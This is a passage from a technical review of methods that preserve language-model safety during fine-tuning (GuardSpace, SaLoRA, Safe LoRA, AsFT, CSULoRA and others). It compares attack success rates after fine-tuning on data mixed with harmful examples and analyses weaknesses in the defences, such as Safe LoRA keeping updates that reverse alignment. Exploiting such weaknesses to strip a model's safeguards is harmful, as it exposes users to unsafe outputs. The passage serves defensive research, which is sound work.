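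SPARD also favours safety examples that resemble the fine-tuning data but differ from one another. It selects a number equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data. With this selection, Qwen's average attack success rate was 9.45%, compared with 15.85% with random examples and 16.51% with the examples most similar to the fine-tuning data, which tend to repeat each other.

Even with randomly chosen safety examples, SPARD did far better than SafeInstr, which used the same share of safety data but under which 73.59% of attacks still succeeded. The alternating steps therefore matter more than how the examples are selected. But as with SafeGrad, the model also gets much more safety training. SPARD draws a safety example after every task step and can train on it whenever the loss on that example is too high, while SafeInstr uses each safety example only as often as the rest of the data.

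The benefit of the selection may not carry over to real attacks. Chen and colleagues took both the harmful training examples and the pool of safe answers from the training portions of the same four datasets, so the selection could include a safe answer to the same prompt the attacker used. A company facing an unfamiliar attack would not have such closely matched examples.

### Fixing the layer outputs on harmful prompts

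SafeGrad and SPARD both add safety training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of projection. GuardSpace trains only on the customer's data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use the same null-space constraint as NSPO but apply it to harmful prompts instead of general tasks. (Zhang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They are a different group from the one behind SPF.)

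GuardSpace builds a projector P from each layer's inputs X on harmful prompts, keeping only the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero. It then replaces LoRA's update BA with BAP. Since PX = 0, BAP doesn't change the layer's outputs on those prompts, whatever values B and A take. Training with Adam therefore can't break the constraint, as in NB-LoRA.

GuardSpace also changes where LoRA starts. It splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how much they contribute to the layer's outputs on harmful prompts, and freezes the important ones. Training begins from the 128 least important components instead of from zero. GuardSpace adjusts the frozen weights so that the model's initial outputs don't change.

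Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were GSM8K problems and 10% were harmful. The harmful score is again the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flags. The original model scored 2.4.

| Starting point for LoRA | Projector | Harmful score | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 56.0 | 23.8 |
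| Zero | Yes | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Least important components | No | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Least important components | Yes | 3.6 | 28.0 |

This is much better evidence for projection than SafeGrad's results, because adding the projector to the same starting point lowered the harmful score by about 50 points, without any safety loss that could explain the difference. The special starting point did little for safety but seems to have helped the model learn mathematics.

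GuardSpace kept harmful scores low across tasks, models and amounts of harmful data. Averaged over film reviews, news topics and mathematics, the harmful score was 2.40 with GuardSpace and 40.53 with ordinary LoRA. When 20% of the math data was harmful, the scores were 2.4 and 60.0, respectively. They were 3.2 and 30.0 on Qwen-2-7B, and 2.8 and 50.0 on Gemma-2-9B.

The evidence on task performance is weaker. GuardSpace averaged 69.75% task accuracy, compared with 67.53% for LoRA, but its trainable matrices had a width of 128, versus 8 for LoRA's. The extra trainable parameters could account for the difference. On Gemma, every method left math accuracy below the original 77.2%, so that test can't show whether GuardSpace preserves the benefit of fine-tuning.

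As with NSPO, the protection is probably only approximate in practice. Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 520 prompts, and an average of eight tokens each would be enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions of a typical layer in Llama-2-7B. They don't give a cutoff for treating small eigenvalues as zero, so it is unclear how many directions fine-tuning could still use.

Using more harmful prompts to build the projector improved safety. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and between 4 and 6 with more than 220, while math accuracy stayed about the same. More prompts block more update directions, but those useful for mathematics apparently remained available. Projectors built from other collections of harmful prompts also gave lower harmful scores than AsFT, a defence that uses weight differences.

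Protecting the prompt may be enough because a refusal usually starts with the first few words of the answer. If the layer outputs on the prompt don't change, neither does the model's choice of first word. Later words also depend on the answer so far, and GuardSpace doesn't collect layer inputs from answers, so its guarantee covers the beginning of a refusal better than the rest.

### Restricting outputs instead of inputs

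Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, put the projector on the other side of the LoRA update:

(I − UUᵀ)BA

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The columns of U are the 32 main directions of the layer's original outputs on harmful prompts and their safe answers. SaLoRA lets the update change the layer's output only in directions at right angles to these.

The two-input layer from the discussion of NSPO shows the difference. Its output on the protected input (1, 2) was (3, 2). GuardSpace's constraint keeps that output fixed. SaLoRA's constraint, with (3, 2) as the only protected direction, lets the output change by any multiple of (2, −3), for example to (5, −1), because such a change leaves its component along (3, 2) the same.

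SaLoRA's restriction also applies to every input, including harmless ones. Any input can trigger a change in the output, but not in the 32 blocked directions. GuardSpace instead limits which inputs can trigger a change and lets the output change in any direction, so neither constraint is simply a stricter version of the other.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the harmless instructions in Alpaca. They built the projector from 70% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and tested on the other 30%. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, with LoRA matrices of width 16. For comparison, it includes Safe LoRA, which uses weight differences to project the finished update.

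| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

SaLoRA prevented most of the damage to safety on the three Llama models. On Mistral, it reduced unsafe answers below the rate before fine-tuning, which preserving the model's existing safety can't explain. Li and colleagues suggest that safety features became relatively stronger as fine-tuning weakened others, but they don't test this.

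They also trained a simple classifier on the original model's layer outputs to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe answers, to check whether the model's internal signals for harmful content survived fine-tuning. The classifier's accuracy dropped by more than ten points in every layer after ordinary LoRA but stayed about the same after SaLoRA. This supports their explanation that LoRA disturbs these signals, though a classifier trained on the original outputs could also fail if the information had only moved to different directions.

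The projection made new tasks harder to learn, so Li and colleagues started the LoRA matrices from directions that were important for the new task. Without this starting point, SaLoRA scored lower than ordinary LoRA on eight tests of common-sense reasoning. With it, and with matrices of width 32, SaLoRA averaged 62.3% and LoRA 60.5%. This advantage came entirely from HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 16.5 points higher. On the other seven tests, it averaged 0.3 points lower than LoRA.

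SaLoRA may not withstand deliberately harmful data. The GuardSpace group tried to reproduce it, but in their setup it consistently did worse than every other defence they compared, so they left it out of their tables. Their fine-tuning data included harmful examples, while Li and colleagues used Alpaca. Training on harmful answers directly rewards changes to the layer outputs on harmful prompts. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, SaLoRA still allows such changes in 4,064 directions, whereas GuardSpace is designed to block them in every direction for inputs like those in its sample.

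## Can the difference between a base model and its aligned version mark the safe directions?

SafeGrad, SPARD, GuardSpace and SaLoRA all need a collection of harmful prompts. Safe LoRA needs only the weights of a base model, which continues text, and those of an aligned version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developers of many open models publish both. Hsu and colleagues use the difference between the two sets of weights as their marker of safety.

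### How Safe LoRA corrects an update

Safe LoRA corrects the finished LoRA update ΔW, one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V.
2. Turn V into a matrix C and compute the "projected" update CΔW.
3. Compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW as it is.

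C multiplies the update from the left, so it acts on the layer's outputs, like SaLoRA's projector. Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for it. The exact one is the textbook projector onto the column space of V, the set of all weighted sums of its columns:

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Their main experiments use a simpler formula, which took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

### The original results

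Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, for a total of 64 matrices per model. In one test, they trained on 100 harmful examples and projected all 64 updates. In another, they mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarize and projected 7 of the 64 updates (about 11%) on Llama-2, using a threshold of 0.35, and about 35% on Llama-3.

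GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (safe) to 5. For the purely harmful data, the usefulness columns show scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. For the summaries, they show Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model and data | Harmfulness before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Usefulness before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
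| Llama-2, harmful only | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3, harmful only | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2, summaries and harmful | 1.058 | 2.63 | 1.297 | 34% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| Llama-3, summaries and harmful | 1.097 | 1.65 | 1.268 | 28.66% | 49.37% | 49.04% |

On the summaries, Safe LoRA removed 85% of the added harmfulness on Llama-2 and 69% on Llama-3, and lowered the Rouge score by less than one point. SafeInstr, which adds ten safety examples to the data, did about as well, with harmfulness scores of 1.32 and 1.236. Neither method worked well on Gemma, where harmfulness rose from 1.03 to 3.80 with plain LoRA and was still 2.21 with Safe LoRA and 3.39 with SafeInstr.

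A higher threshold replaces more updates, which makes the model safer but worse at its new task. On Llama-2, only a few matrices had a very low cosine, and projecting those few gave the best balance. Hsu and colleagues had to project more matrices as the share of harmful data grew, from 7 at 10% to 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. Harmfulness stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 with projection but rose to 3.9 without it.

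A company doesn't know in advance how much of a customer's data is harmful, so it would have to choose the threshold by testing the model on harmful prompts and on the task. So although Safe LoRA computes the correction without data, it probably needs some data to choose the threshold. The right threshold also varies between models. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used values from 0.85 to 0.95, and used Zephyr-7B as the aligned model because Mistral-7B-Instruct gave poor results.

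### The exact projector should change nothing

The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If V is square and invertible, then

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

so the exact projector is the identity matrix, and the "projected" update is the original update. The reason is that the columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so there is nothing outside it to remove. The cosine in the third step is always 1, and no threshold below 1 would ever trigger a correction.

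Suppose V is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.01. Alignment then changed the first direction 20 times as much as the second, but the exact projector treats the two alike because it depends only on whether alignment changed a direction at all. Full training of a large matrix probably changes every direction at least slightly.

The published results don't fit this algebra. On the purely harmful data, the exact formula gave a harmfulness score of 1.18 and an MT-Bench score of 5.96. The identity would have left these at plain LoRA's scores of 4.66 and 4.54, so the matrix that Hsu and colleagues computed was not the identity.

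Rounding errors are one possible explanation. Computing VᵀV squares the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions, from 20 to 400 in the example. In a real matrix, the ratio can be so large that rounding erases the weakest directions, which makes the computed inverse unreliable. Or the software may have dropped the weakest directions by design, as many routines do, which would give a true projector onto the stronger ones. In either case, the result depends on a numerical cutoff that the formula doesn't contain. In Llama-3-8B, the value matrices have fewer outputs than inputs, so VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined for them.

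### The fast formula shrinks the update

The fast formula distinguishes strong directions from weak ones, but it doesn't produce a projector, which is a matrix that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. In the example, ‖V‖ is about 0.2, so C is diagonal with entries of about 0.2 and 0.0005. Applying C twice changes those factors to about 0.04 and 0.00000025.

| Update (one column) | Cosine with its projection | After the exact formula | After the fast formula |
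|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.0005) |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.12 | (0.1, 1) | (0.02, 0.0005) |

With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would leave the first two updates unchanged and replace the third with its projection, which is about 2% as long. If it projected every update, as in the test on purely harmful data, even the first would lose 80% of its length, although it lies exactly along the direction that alignment changed most.

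With real matrices, the update probably shrinks much more. The fast formula multiplies each of V's perpendicular output directions by a different factor. These factors add up to ‖V‖, which for a square matrix is the number of rows times the typical size (the root mean square) of an entry of V, so the average factor equals that typical size. In language models of this kind, a weight is typically a few hundredths, and alignment training changes it by much less than its own size. If the typical change is 0.001, the average factor is 0.001 and the correction removes 99.9% of the update. Even a typical change of 0.02 would give an average factor of only 0.02.

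An update might keep more of its length if it lay along V's strongest directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the difference between the two versions of Llama-2-7B has an effective rank of about 700 out of roughly 4,000, meaning that about 700 directions account for most of it. If those directions were equally strong and the typical change were 0.001, an update lying entirely within them would keep about 0.6% of its length. An update along one exceptionally strong direction could keep more.

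So Safe LoRA may restore safety by undoing the fine-tuning in the matrices it projects. The Llama-2 scores fit this explanation. After Hsu and colleagues projected every update, the model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, nearly the same as the untouched model's 1.058 and 6.31. When they trained all the weights on the harmful examples instead of using LoRA, the projected model scored 1.05 and 6.40. The attack success rate was 3.03% in both cases, the same as the untouched model's. On Llama-3, fine-tuning had raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and projection lowered it to 5.05.

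This is an inference, since Hsu and colleagues don't report the length of the updates before and after projection. A hundred harmful examples teach a model little worth keeping, so a perfect safety filter might also return the model to roughly where it started. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Safe LoRA's MT-Bench score was 5.62, between plain LoRA's 5.06 and the untouched model's 6.31, which doesn't look like complete erasure. But when Hsu and colleagues compared the two formulas, the fast one scored 6.35 on the same dataset, and they don't explain the difference.

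In the harmful-only test, Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix because the distance between ΔW and CΔW was unusually large. They took this as a sign that training had moved the weights in an unsafe direction. But if C removes nearly all of ΔW, that distance is roughly the length of the update and depends little on its direction.

Both formulas also ignore the sign of an update. An update equal to −V would turn the aligned model back into the unsafe base model. In the diagonal example, the cosine between this update and its projection is 0.999, so Safe LoRA would keep the update unchanged.

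### When only a few matrices change

The summarization results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that Safe LoRA just restores the original model. With 7 matrices projected, Llama-2 scored 49.79% on Rouge, compared with 34% before fine-tuning, so it kept nearly everything it had learned about the task. With 34 matrices projected, more than half the total, it still scored 49.71%.

They don't show that the projection keeps anything useful within a matrix. In the main test, the method left 57 of the 64 updates unchanged, and these could account for the summarizing skill. Setting the other seven to zero might have made the model just as safe. That would still be a useful method, but it would use V only to choose which matrices to reset, not to find the safe directions inside them. The cosine could still identify the matrices that did the most harm, because it doesn't depend on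 how much C shrinks an update. Hsu and colleagues could have checked whether the projection matters by zeroing the same seven updates, and whether the selection matters by projecting seven random ones.

### A penalty during training

Yang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at AAAI 2026, object that Safe LoRA corrects each matrix separately after training, which can disrupt features that depend on several layers and discard part of what the model has learned. AsFT instead uses the weight difference during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

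task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

The penalty is meant to let the model move freely along V and to restrain it in every other direction. Yang and colleagues base this on a comparison of how far they could move a model's weights along V, and along a harmful direction, before the model became unsafe. They found the harmful direction by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful data and subtracting the aligned model's weights from the result. The safe distance along V was 13 times the safe distance along the harmful direction on Llama-2-7B, 44 times on Qwen-2-7B and 67 times on Gemma-2-9B. They call the region in which the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin".

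A developer usually doesn't know the harmful direction, so AsFT treats everything at right angles to V as potentially harmful. Yang and colleagues support this by reporting an average cosine of 0.0006 between V and the harmful directions. This is weak support, because in a space with millions of dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to V, including those that a useful task needs. For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, chance would give a cosine of about 0.0002. They also report a cosine of 0.0085 between V and random directions, and see the difference between the two cosines as evidence that V contains safety information. But 0.0085 is about 35 times what independent random directions should give, so it is unclear what the comparison measures.

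AsFT also uses Safe LoRA's fast formula for C. In the diagonal example, I − C has entries of about 0.8 and 0.9995, so the penalty is somewhat weaker along the direction that alignment changed most. With a real V, the entries of C are probably so small that I − C is almost the identity. The penalty is then close to λ‖ΔW‖², which discourages any large change to the weights and barely depends on V.

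This would also explain the result of their ablation, which penalized movement along V instead, using ‖CΔW‖². Harmful scores stayed high at every λ tested, and they conclude that the constraint's direction is what matters. But if C shrinks updates to a few thousandths of their length, this penalty is around 100,000 times weaker than the one it replaced, so it would have had almost no effect whichever directions were safe.

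AsFT works well, whatever the reason. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, 10% of them harmful.

| Task | Harmful score, LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Task score, LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 48.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K math | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
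| Instructions | 20.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 49.8 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Average | 35.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 65.6 |

AsFT was safer and scored higher than Safe LoRA on all four tasks. About 70% of its average advantage in safety comes from the math task, where Safe LoRA did badly. On the news task, AsFT also had lower harmful scores than Safe LoRA on Llama-3-8B (15.2 against 26.4), Qwen-2-7B (5.2 against 8.4) and Gemma-2-9B (6.0 against 8.4).

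Any λ between 0.1 and 10 gave a good balance, and accuracy fell above 10. An ordinary penalty on the size of the update could easily behave the same way, and comparing AsFT with one is the test most needed here. Lisa, the closest method to such a penalty in these experiments, averaged a harmful score of 10.8 in its better version, between AsFT and Safe LoRA. But Lisa also trains on safety data, so its score can't show how well a size penalty alone would work.

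For cases where no base model is available, Yang and colleagues tested a version of AsFT that estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. On the news task, its harmful score averaged 9.0 over five dataset sizes, compared with 14.8 for plain fine-tuning and 3.2 for standard AsFT. Avoiding directions estimated to be harmful therefore worked less well than restraining almost every direction, as standard AsFT does. This result is easier to explain if much of AsFT's benefit comes from keeping the update small.

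### Shrinking the update less abruptly

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) returns to correcting the finished update, but uses true projectors instead of the fast formula. It applies singular value decomposition to V and keeps the strongest directions that together account for 95% of its squared length. This gives a projector P for the layer's outputs and a projector Q for its inputs. The cutoff prevents P and Q from becoming the identity even when V is invertible. In the diagonal example, the first direction alone accounts for 99.8%, so P and Q both keep the first coordinate and remove the second.

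The two projectors split the update into four blocks:

- PΔWQ, which lies inside the aligned directions on both sides
- PΔW(I − Q), which lies inside them only on the output side
- (I − P)ΔWQ, which lies inside them only on the input side
- (I − P)ΔW(I − Q), which lies outside them on both sides

CSULoRA then looks for an update X that stays close to ΔW but has less in the last three blocks:

minimize ½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

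where the sum covers those three blocks. The blocks are at right angles to each other, so each one can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for a block to zero gives X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0, and therefore

X_b = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

The block inside the aligned directions on both sides has no penalty and stays unchanged. For each other block, λ_b is the block's squared length divided by the sum of the fully aligned block's squared length and 5% of the whole update's squared length. A block that makes up most of the update therefore shrinks the most, but it keeps at least 1/21 of its length. The last step finds the closest matrix with the adapter's original rank, so that the result still fits into LoRA's two thin matrices.

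Suppose the update in the diagonal example has rows (1, 1) and (1, 4). The squared lengths of the four blocks are 1, 1, 1 and 16, so the reference value is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95. The mixed blocks have λ = 0.51 and shrink from 1 to 0.66. The outer block has λ = 8.2 and shrinks from 4 to 0.43. Before the last step, the corrected update has rows (1, 0.66) and (0.66, 0.43). The largest entry has become the smallest, so the "soft" correction can still shrink an entry heavily.

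Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions mixed with 1,000 harmful examples. They measured the new skill with IFEval and safety with AdvBench, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase. The comparison also included SPLoRA, which deletes the updates of layers it classifies as harmful to safety.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success (%) | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, attack success (%) |
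|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| SPLoRA | 81.21 | 52.31 | 86.77 | 50.19 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

CSULoRA made both models at least as safe as they were before fine-tuning. It kept 60% of the gain in instruction following on Llama and all of it on Gemma, so it did much more than restore the original weights. The improvement in safety over the original models means little, because it amounts to only five or six of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

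Safe LoRA failed completely on Llama, possibly because of the threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 0.5, the default in the released code. They found that at 0.35, the value from the original Llama-2 test, Safe LoRA projected very few matrices and made almost no difference. They didn't search for a threshold that suited each model, although the original results suggest Safe LoRA needs one.

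On Gemma, Safe LoRA worked nearly as well as CSULoRA and kept the whole gain on IFEval. SPLoRA had an attack success rate of 50.19% on the same model, so deleting updates is not enough if the method picks the wrong layers or too few of them. Comparing SPLoRA with Safe LoRA doesn't directly test whether Safe LoRA's projection is better than deletion, because the two methods choose their layers differently.

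The comparison covers two small models, each trained with a single random seed, and doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. It also doesn't show whether CSULoRA needs V. In the worked example, the correction reduces the update to about a third of its length, and multiplying a harmful update by one third might restore much of the safety without any knowledge of the aligned directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues don't compare CSULoRA with such uniform shrinking. They acknowledge that the weight difference may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with learning unrelated to safety.

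## How should the protected directions be estimated, and how often?

Estimating the protected directions from gradients or layer inputs, unlike estimating them from weight differences, requires example texts and several further decisions. Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from ablations, in which researchers change one setting at a time and retrain the model.

### Weights or layer inputs?

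Some methods use singular value decomposition to rank a layer's input directions by how much the layer's weights amplify them, then block changes along the top ones. Zhou and Xie (2026) object in *Fora* that these directions summarize everything the model has learned, so they may not be the ones a particular skill uses.

Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, and a skill uses only the second input. Protecting the strongest weight direction then blocks changes that don't affect the skill and allows the ones that would damage it.

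Fora takes its directions from the skill's own inputs. It runs 500 to 1,000 unlabelled texts through the model, finds the 16 main directions of the inputs to each layer, and blocks changes along them. To test the argument, Zhou and Xie replaced these directions with the 100 strongest input directions of the weights and changed nothing else in the method. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, with five random seeds per setting. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. COGS is a test of turning sentences into logical formulas.

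| New task | Skill to keep | Before | No protection | Weight directions | Input directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Translation (perplexity) | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| GSM8K math | Translation (perplexity) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Translation | GSM8K math (%) | 49.70 | 47.43 | 47.05 | 48.84 |

Protecting the weight directions was slightly worse than no protection in all three settings, while protecting the input directions prevented most of the damage. New-task scores hardly differed. The second row is weak evidence because perplexity varied by about 0.2 between seeds even before training. The first and third rows are more convincing, though the damage was mild and the model was small.

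The same thing happened with LoRA. After the model learned COGS, its translation perplexity was 4.54 with plain LoRA, 4.54 with a method that protects weight directions, and 4.38 with Fora, which protects input directions. These results don't directly test Safe LoRA or AsFT, because those methods use the difference between two models' weights, which is more specific than the weights of one model.

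Sun and colleagues compared protected directions taken from gradients (OGPSA) with those taken from layer inputs (GPM) on Qwen2.5-7B with SFT. GPM protected instruction following almost as well as OGPSA, scoring 61.92 on IFEval against 63.03, with 57.30 for training without protection. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, GPM scored only 1.06, compared with 3.61 for OGPSA and 0.79 without protection. That gap may come more from timing than from the source of the directions, because GPM computes its directions once per task and OGPSA keeps recomputing them.

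### Which examples?

OGPSA usually uses two gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Sun and colleagues also tried each gradient alone and a single gradient averaged over both datasets.

| Protected gradients | SFT: SimpleQA | SFT: IFEval | SFT: HHH | DPO: SimpleQA | DPO: IFEval | DPO: HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 57.30 | 88.34 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 |
| Helpfulness | 1.16 | 58.04 | 87.50 | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 |
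| Truthfulness | 3.70 | 62.85 | 87.92 | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 |
| One mixed gradient | 3.49 | 63.40 | 88.74 | 3.28 | 61.00 | 89.21 |
| Two separate gradients | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.07 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 |

With DPO, the two separate gradients gave the best balance. With SFT, the single mixed gradient scored higher on IFEval and HHH and only slightly lower on SimpleQA, though Sun and colleagues describe the SFT results as consistent with the DPO results. Nearly all the benefit in SFT came from the truthfulness gradient. The helpfulness gradient did almost nothing for instruction following, which one would expect it to protect.

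The labels may therefore be misleading. Sun and colleagues also replaced both datasets with 200 GSM8K problems. SimpleQA still rose to 3.44, although school-level math has little to do with obscure facts, and IFEval reached 60.63. This is probably because the math and truthfulness gradients both capture something general, such as the habit of answering a question directly instead of refusing. That fits the earlier suspicion that OGPSA's SimpleQA gains reflect willingness to answer rather than recovered knowledge. The swap did not make the model less safe. It refused 66.2% of the harmful WildChat requests, compared with 64.2% without protection and 57.6% with the usual reference data.

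For NSPO, Niu and colleagues compared projectors built from common-sense text, math, code and a mixture. They recommend the mixture because it preserved general ability best, but on Qwen its average over the seven general tests was 59.34, against 59.33 for common-sense text, 59.33 for math and 59.17 for code. A projector built from code alone kept the math scores as high as one built from math. Perhaps different kinds of text share most of their layer inputs, or the training was too short to do much damage under any projector.

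### How many examples?

OGPSA needs very few examples to estimate each gradient. With SFT, the IFEval score was 61.74 with 50 examples per gradient, 63.22 with 100, and 63.03 with either 150 or 200. OGPSA draws a fresh batch from the reference set each time it recomputes a gradient, so a larger reference set adds variety but doesn't make any one gradient more precise.

With DPO, the same four sizes gave IFEval scores of 61.18, 64.33, 61.92 and 63.40. There is no plausible reason for 150 examples to be worse than 100, so differences of two or three points in these ablations may be noise. The 2.4-point IFEval advantage of two separate gradients over a mixed one under DPO is therefore hard to trust.

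The number of safety examples matters more in SafeGrad, and how many are needed depends on the safety loss. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on film reviews with 10% harmful data. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 when the safety loss was a KL penalty against the original model, and 31.5 when it was ordinary SFT on refusals. With the KL loss, twenty examples lowered the score to 3.5, and using 200 brought no further improvement. The SFT loss needed at least 100 examples for comparable safety.

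Yi and colleagues attribute this to the richer signal of the KL loss. Memorization is probably another reason. A model trained repeatedly on the same ten refusals soon reproduces them perfectly, so the SFT gradient falls close to zero and carries little information about which changes would harm safety. The KL loss rises whenever the model drifts from its original behaviour on those prompts, even if it still gives the right refusal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the direction is estimated, though, because SafeGrad also trains on the safety loss.

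### An average or a subspace?

Averaging gradients over examples can hide harm, as A-GEM's average over old tasks does. Suppose two examples of a skill have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), so a method that protects only the average still allows updates along (0, 1), although 90% of the gradients' total squared length lies in that direction. To first order, a step in that direction lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other by the same amount, so the average loss doesn't change.

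Chen and colleagues, whose method reduces needless refusals, avoid this by stacking the gradients of individual harmful prompts as rows of a matrix and applying singular value decomposition. They keep the top directions that together account for most of the gradients' total squared length, as GPM does for layer inputs. In the example, the first direction they would keep is (0, 1).

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful prompts resembled one another and, as in the SPF experiments, were concentrated in a few directions, while those of harmless prompts were more spread out. A single average gradient therefore summarizes refusal better than it summarizes general skill, so SafeGrad's estimation problem is probably easier than OGPSA's.

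### How large should the subspace be?

Raising NSPO's eigenvalue threshold leaves more room for safety training but protects general skills less. Using more sample texts with a fixed threshold does the opposite. Each eigenvalue is a sum over all the sampled tokens, so four times as many texts make the eigenvalues about four times as large, which closes off roughly the same directions as dividing the threshold by four.

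Niu and colleagues report that using more samples preserves more general ability but reduces safety somewhat, and that a moderate threshold gives the best balance. The table shows unweighted averages of their scores for Qwen over six safety tests and seven general ones.

| Setting | Attack success (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| 512 texts | 4.1 | 58.8 |
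| 1,024 texts | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 texts | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 texts | 4.5 | 59.2 |
| Threshold 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |

The expected trade-off appears between 512 and 1,024 texts but not beyond, where attacks became slightly less successful again. Changing the threshold a hundredfold moves both scores in the expected direction, but only by about 0.5 and 0.2 points. Noise could explain much of these differences, since four rows in the NSPO paper's appendix appear to use the same default settings, yet their average attack success rates range from 4.4% to 4.9%.

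The size of Fora's subspace also made little difference. When Zhou and Xie varied the number of protected input directions from 4 to 64, the retained math score moved by at most 0.4 points. But unprotected training caused a loss of only 2.3 points in that setting. In the NB-LoRA experiments, where unprotected training caused a loss of about 50 points, blocking too few directions did serious harm. So 16 directions may not be enough when severe damage is expected.

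### How often to recompute the directions

Gradients go out of date as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues varied how often OGPSA recomputed its two gradients during a DPO run of about 79 steps on Qwen.

| Recomputed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
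| Never | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
| No projection | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |

Updating the gradients frequently improved SimpleQA scores and made the model safer, but it lowered MMLU scores, which were highest when the gradients were never updated. IFEval scores were lowest with the most frequent updates. Updating every five steps is a reasonable compromise, but not clearly the best setting for general ability.

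In SFT, gradients computed only at the start gave 1.02 on SimpleQA and 58.04 on IFEval, barely above the 0.79 and 57.30 of unprotected training. Updating them every 5, 15 or 30 steps raised the scores to 3.56 to 3.68 and 61.92 to 64.14, so a few updates over the run were enough.

One possible reason is that the starting model has not yet lost any skill. Once safety training has begun to damage a skill, the gradient of that skill's loss shows which changes would make the damage worse. Before then, the gradient may mostly reflect how the wording of the reference answers differs from the model's own.

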